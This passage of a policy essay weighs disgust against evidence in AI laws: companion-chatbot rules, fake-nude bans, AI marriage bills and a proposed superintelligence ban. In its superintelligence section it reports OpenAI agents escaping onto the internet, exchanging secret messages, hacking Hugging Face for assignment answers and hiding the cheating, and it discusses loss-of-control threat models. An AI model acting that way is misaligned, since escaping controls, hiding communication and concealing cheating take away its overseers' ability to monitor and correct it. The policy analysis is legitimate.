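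SB 243 follows risk most closely in how it determines which products to cover. It exempts a video game character only if the character can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and can't keep up a conversation about anything besides the game. It exempts a voice assistant only if the assistant doesn't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response. Both exemptions depend on what the product can do, while New York's toy ban depends partly on what the product looks like.

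Lobbying, like disgust, can make a law's boundaries odd. McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, have helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. If a law covers a small company's companion app but not a similar feature in a popular assistant, lobbying may explain the difference better than disgust does.

It is too early to tell whether support would survive contrary evidence, but some of these legislatures have arranged to collect evidence. Besides New York's toy study and California's reports on referrals, the July version of Adam's Law would give researchers access to anonymised data from company audits. Published descriptions of the GUARD Act mention no similar arrangement. Senator Richard Blumenthal, its co-sponsor, cited the experience of social media in arguing for the bill, saying "I'm done with 'trust us'", according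 to his office. That is a good reason to regulate the companies, but not to choose a ban over audits, which would make trust unnecessary.

The GUARD Act and New York's law on features therefore seem to reflect excessive caution more than disgust. Their supporters were responding to a real harm but chose rules that cover much more than that harm. Neither law singles out sex. New York's rule would bar a chatbot from posing as a child's football coach, a role few people find disgusting, just as it would bar one from posing as a boyfriend.

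### Marriage with AI and fake nude images

Bills against marriage with AI are the hardest to explain as a response to harm. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar the state from recognising a marriage between a person and an AI system, or between two AI systems. Ohio already doesn't let anyone marry a chatbot, so this clause would not stop anything that is happening now.

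A supporter could still argue that a company controlling someone's AI spouse might end up exercising a spouse's legal powers, such as inheriting property or making medical decisions. This practical worry is sensible, but a rule about inheritance and medical decisions would address it directly. Refusing to use the word "marriage" mainly protects an idea of what marriage is. This is a mild form of legal moralism, since the bill would make such a marriage void but wouldn't imprison anyone.

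The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply in December 2026, covers a product that disgusts many people and has clear victims. The apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. The person in the photograph hasn't agreed to this and may be humiliated, be blackmailed or lose a job. That person would have the same complaint even if nobody found the image disgusting.

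The ban also doesn't depend on the unresolved question of how a product affects its user's character. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague has already wronged her, so regulators don't have to know whether he will later assault someone. An adult's erotic conversation with an invented character has no comparable victim. But if the user asks the chatbot to imitate that colleague, she has a complaint even if no picture exists.

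## What does this record imply for regulating advanced AI?

The US Congress passed its own law on fake nude images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), although the dangers under discussion include major cyberattacks and people losing control of the systems.

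Disgust could explain the difference, because it responds to bodies, sex and things that look human. A cyberattack involves none of these, and neither does a company becoming too powerful because it owns the best AI. If legislators follow their disgust, they will deal with sexual products first and may never address the larger dangers.

### Fake nudes and frontier models in Congress

The two subjects moved at different speeds. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously on 13 February 2025, and the House passed it in April (Privacy Daily, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*, 2025). President Trump signed it on 19 May (Orrick, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, 2025).

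Legislation on frontier AI safety has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

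Disgust looks less important in a wider comparison. The entry on the No FAKES Act comes from Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills.

| Measure | Subject | Progress in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| CREEPER Act | Childlike dolls | Passed the House in 2018; no Senate vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images published without consent | No House vote in 2024; law in 2025 |
| GUARD Act | AI companions for minors | Passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026; still a bill |
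| No FAKES Act | Unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Still only introduced in June 2026 |
| Senate frontier-safety draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

The CREEPER Act concerned the most repellent product in the table, and it failed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not become law in 2024 because House leaders did not bring it to a vote, although fake nudes were as disgusting that year as when it passed. Deseret News (2025) attributes much of the change to Trump, who pushed for the bill after Melania Trump had made it a focus of her work. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of frontier AI, and his position alone might account for much of the contrast.

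Identifiable victims also helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass. TIME traces the law to victims' suffering and activism, and Senator Ted Cruz, who led the bill, credited survivors who told their stories. A senator who meets a teenager whose classmates faked a nude picture of her can immediately understand what they did. Loss of control of a superintelligent machine hasn't happened yet, so nobody can testify about it. The frontier draft would also cost companies much more than deleting pictures, which gives them more reason to lobby against it.

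The No FAKES Act fits the disgust explanation better. Actors and singers whose voices people copy are identifiable victims too, but the bill isn't mainly about sex, and it has not advanced. That may also be because it divides powerful industries, unlike a law against revenge porn.

California is a counterexample because it regulated frontier models slightly before it restricted sexual content from companion chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed a strict frontier-safety bill in 2024, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He signed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, about two weeks later.

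Fear can also get legislators' attention. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The evidence that disgust draws attention away from frontier AI is therefore weak. But if Congress acts fastest when victims can testify, it may act too late on a danger whose first incident harms a great many people.

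### Would proof of safety change anyone's mind?

Some people oppose AI whatever its benefits, just as some oppose genetically modified food. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI and found outright opposition ranging from 6% to 44%. Most opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction: they would not change their view if AI proved beneficial, objected to a little of it as much as to a lot, and thought it wrong everywhere. Even if every opponent had been this absolute, the highest figure would be just below the 46% absolute opposition that Scott and colleagues found for genetically modified food.

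The researchers also found that one general attitude explained people's answers about different uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, better than separate judgments of risk and benefit did, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). That attitude is unlikely to be sexual disgust, because a romantic chatbot may disgust people but a legal tool probably won't.

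Gray and Schein dismissed absolute opposition to modified food as empty because ticking a box requires no sacrifice. The AI researchers partly answered this objection by contacting earlier participants again, 75 and 573 days later, and giving them a task in which using AI was an advantage. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralising it. Their earlier answers therefore predicted how readily they gave up an advantage, though avoiding a tool is different from wanting the state to ban it.

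The same team analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found more moral language about AI than about modified food or vaccines, with the sharpest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. This is weaker evidence of rigidity, because a journalist writing about a chatbot that endangered a child has good reason to use moral words.

Refusing to bargain can also be right. Most people would reject slavery however profitable it was, and few would call that a failure to follow the evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, therefore measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons separately from doubts about how well they work. It includes the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, a view that a person can hold after careful thought. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo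 de Mello (2026) accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable but asks whether it is.

Another problem with the survey question is that it asks people to imagine that AI has proved beneficial. Those who don't trust AI companies may find this as hard to imagine as Haidt's participants found it to believe that the siblings came to no harm. Opponents in the AI surveys usually gave practical reasons for their position, which may have been rationalisations of a moral reaction or their real reasons. Enthusiasts may be just as rigid, so it would also be worth asking them whether any evidence of danger would make them support a ban.

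*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) found that disgust played a small role in attitudes to mind uploading, a technology that does not exist. The researchers told 952 people in the United States and Finland about a scientist who copies his mind onto a computer. Tiny machines replace his brain cells one by one, his body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Leon Kass, the defender of repugnance, had openly appealed to disgust when he condemned such technologies.

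Although the story contains no sex, people more prone to sexual disgust condemned the scientist more in the two studies that measured disgust sensitivity. Pathogen disgust made no difference. Approval, rated on a seven-point scale, was lower by slightly less than a fifth of a point for each extra point on the sexual disgust scale, which also had seven points. People who knew more science fiction approved more, and this effect was somewhat larger. In the last study, sexual disgust, knowledge of science fiction and concern for purity together explained only 9% of the differences in approval.

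The researchers began without specific hypotheses, but they found the link between sexual disgust and disapproval in one study and replicated it in a second, with 303 Finns. They suggest that people may object to treating the mind as an instrument. General traditionalism might also explain both the disgust and the disapproval. When participants rated how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average was below 3 out of 7, so the study gives little reason to expect widespread revulsion at advanced AI.

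### Doll bans and the ban on superintelligence

If acting without proof were a sign of disgust, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be an obvious example. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Texas sets for promoting childlike dolls.

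| | Bans on childlike dolls | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | More children abused | Humanity loses control of its future, or dies out |
| Could a later government correct the mistake? | Yes, though not for children already abused | Perhaps not |
| Stated mechanism | Dolls lower inhibitions or normalise abuse | AI escapes its developers' control and acts against people |
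| Direct evidence | No study shows that dolls cause abuse | AI agents have escaped controls, but none has overthrown a government |
| Use of experts | From a federal review in South Australia to an untested claim in Kentucky | A briefing for senators, endorsements from AI company staff, a planned advisory board |

Supporters of the bill have a stronger case for precaution than supporters of the doll bans, because the possible harm is far larger and a legislature that waits for proof may get it too late to act. They can also point to real incidents. In July 2026, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie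 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

Justice Offenloch wanted at least some knowledge that positively supports a suspected danger. The OpenAI incident meets that standard for the claim that AI systems can escape control, but not for the prediction that a more capable system would then disempower humanity.

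Some people who build the technology also support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Nobody in the doll industry gave comparable testimony. But people choose whether to sign a statement, so the signatures show only that some insiders are alarmed and can't be used to estimate how many.

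The campaign's language is closer to fear and anger than to disgust, because it evokes attack rather than contamination. Sanders speaks of "frightening" news and "Big Tech oligarchs". Pinsent Masons reported that a lawmaker in Britain who wants a similar ban described superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

Opponents object to how much the bill would cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.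 Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The evidence that some agents escaped a test does not justify treating every system with a precursor trait as a step towards catastrophe.

Congress also has less drastic options, such as another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would require developers to take part in federal testing before they deploy an advanced system, and would fine those who don't at least $1 million a day. Supporters of a ban can reply that testing before deployment comes too late if the system escapes during development, as OpenAI's agents did.

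The inequality used for the German ban also applies here, but the harms on its two sides now differ in seriousness. With dolls, the harm on both sides was child abuse, so its seriousness cancelled out. The main tradeoff in banning superintelligence is between a possible catastrophe and delayed benefits, such as new medicines. Suppose that superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a ban would prevent this but lead to 10 million deaths by delaying cures. The ban would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be justified even though the catastrophe is very unlikely.

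If the ban instead only moved development to less careful countries and raised the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, it would cause 80 million more deaths on average, in addition to the 10 million from delay. Both choices again risk the same harm, so its size no longer favours a ban. The sponsors propose international agreements and export controls to keep development from moving, but nobody knows whether enough countries would cooperate. All these numbers are invented, and a large enough imaginary catastrophe could justify almost any law. Legislators therefore need evidence, however rough, about the probabilities and how a ban would change them.

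The case for some early control of frontier AI is stronger than the case for imprisoning doll owners, because the danger is greater and part of the process that would cause it has already occurred. The bill's broad list of banned traits is much harder to defend than early control itself.

### Can revulsion be useful?

Campaigners might use disgust to win support for AI rules that people would otherwise ignore. Fake nudes are easier to explain to voters than a test of a model's ability to hack, and the CREEPER Act attracted a large petition. Laws on sexual content can also create procedures that are useful against other harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up removal procedures, which Congress could later extend to other harmful fakes, such as videos that impersonate someone to steal money.

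A bill that is politically hard to oppose may become a badly drafted law. Encryption advocates objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act on privacy grounds, and one critic called it only "half-right" because it contained language that Congress could have fixed, but only two House members voted against it. A politician who opposes a bill against revenge porn risks appearing to defend it, so even criticism that would improve the bill is unwelcome. The doll laws had similar problems with definitions and exemptions.

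Any strong alarm, not just disgust, can lead to poor drafting by making legislators value speed over precision. The superintelligence bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI, although fear of that process is one of the main reasons for restricting superintelligence. Disgust also isn't always enough to pass a bill, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act stalled in the House in 2024.

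Unlike fear of a machine, disgust also spreads easily from a product to its users. A campaign that made companion AI seem repulsive might discourage lonely people from admitting that they depend on it. Victims' testimony can attract attention without stigmatizing users, and legislators can check whether the proposed law would prevent what happened to the victims.

### A procedure for legislators

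Legislators cannot remove their feelings before they vote, but they can make it harder for any feeling to take the place of evidence:

1. Name the people the product could harm and explain each step by which it could harm them. Mark the steps that nobody has tested.
2. Consult experts before drafting, including some who are likely to oppose the rule, and answer their objections in public.
3. Define the rule's scope by what creates the risk. Ask whether it would cover an equally dangerous product that disgusted or frightened nobody, and whether a less restrictive rule would work.
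4. Fund research on the untested steps, and exempt the researchers from the ban where necessary.
5. Set a review date, and say in advance what findings would tighten, relax or end the rule.

Casar's next proposal would be a good test, because Congress could still shape it. In November 2026, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

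The possible victims are members of the public, who could be harmed through a sequence of four steps: AI speeds up AI research, new models arrive faster than anyone can test them, a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and the model or someone using it causes serious harm. METR's estimate supports the first step. OpenAI's two-week delay in noticing its agents' escape gives some support to the third, since it shows that a leading company can miss dangerous behaviour. Congress would need to ask for evidence on the second and fourth. It could not require proof that someone has already suffered the worst outcome, because that would rule out any law until it was too late.

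Before drafting a criminal ban on dangerous automation, a committee could ask how an inspector would tell it from ordinary programming help. It could put the question to METR, safety and security staff from several companies, and researchers who expect shortages of computing power to slow AI down. If none of them can answer, the ban would be as hard to obey as a doll law that never defines "childlike".

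Any restriction should be much narrower than a ban on all AI that could "greatly accelerate" research, which might cover a tool that finds programming errors. Congress could start by requiring the companies that train the largest models to limit systems that design and run training experiments without a person's approval. The limits would last until outside testers had examined the latest model. This would keep useful tools available while slowing AI development at the point where testing might fall behind. If testers still couldn't keep up, Congress would have a reason to consider a full pause.

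Research money should go to independent measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development and how often testers miss dangerous abilities. To measure how often they miss them, one team could hide a dangerous ability in a model and see whether a second team finds it. The law would have to let researchers possess such a model under secure conditions, or it would block the research just as bans on dolls have blocked clinical trials.

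Because the technology changes quickly, Congress should review the rule after a year or two. It could agree to relax the limits if testers reliably find the hidden abilities, and to tighten them if another escape goes unnoticed for days. New York's ban on chatbot toys will lapse after five years, which is reasonable because few people would suffer much if letting it lapse were a mistake. For a danger that might be irreversible, it would be safer to keep the rule in force and require Congress to hold a recorded vote on whether to change it, so that companies couldn't end the rule by delaying the vote.
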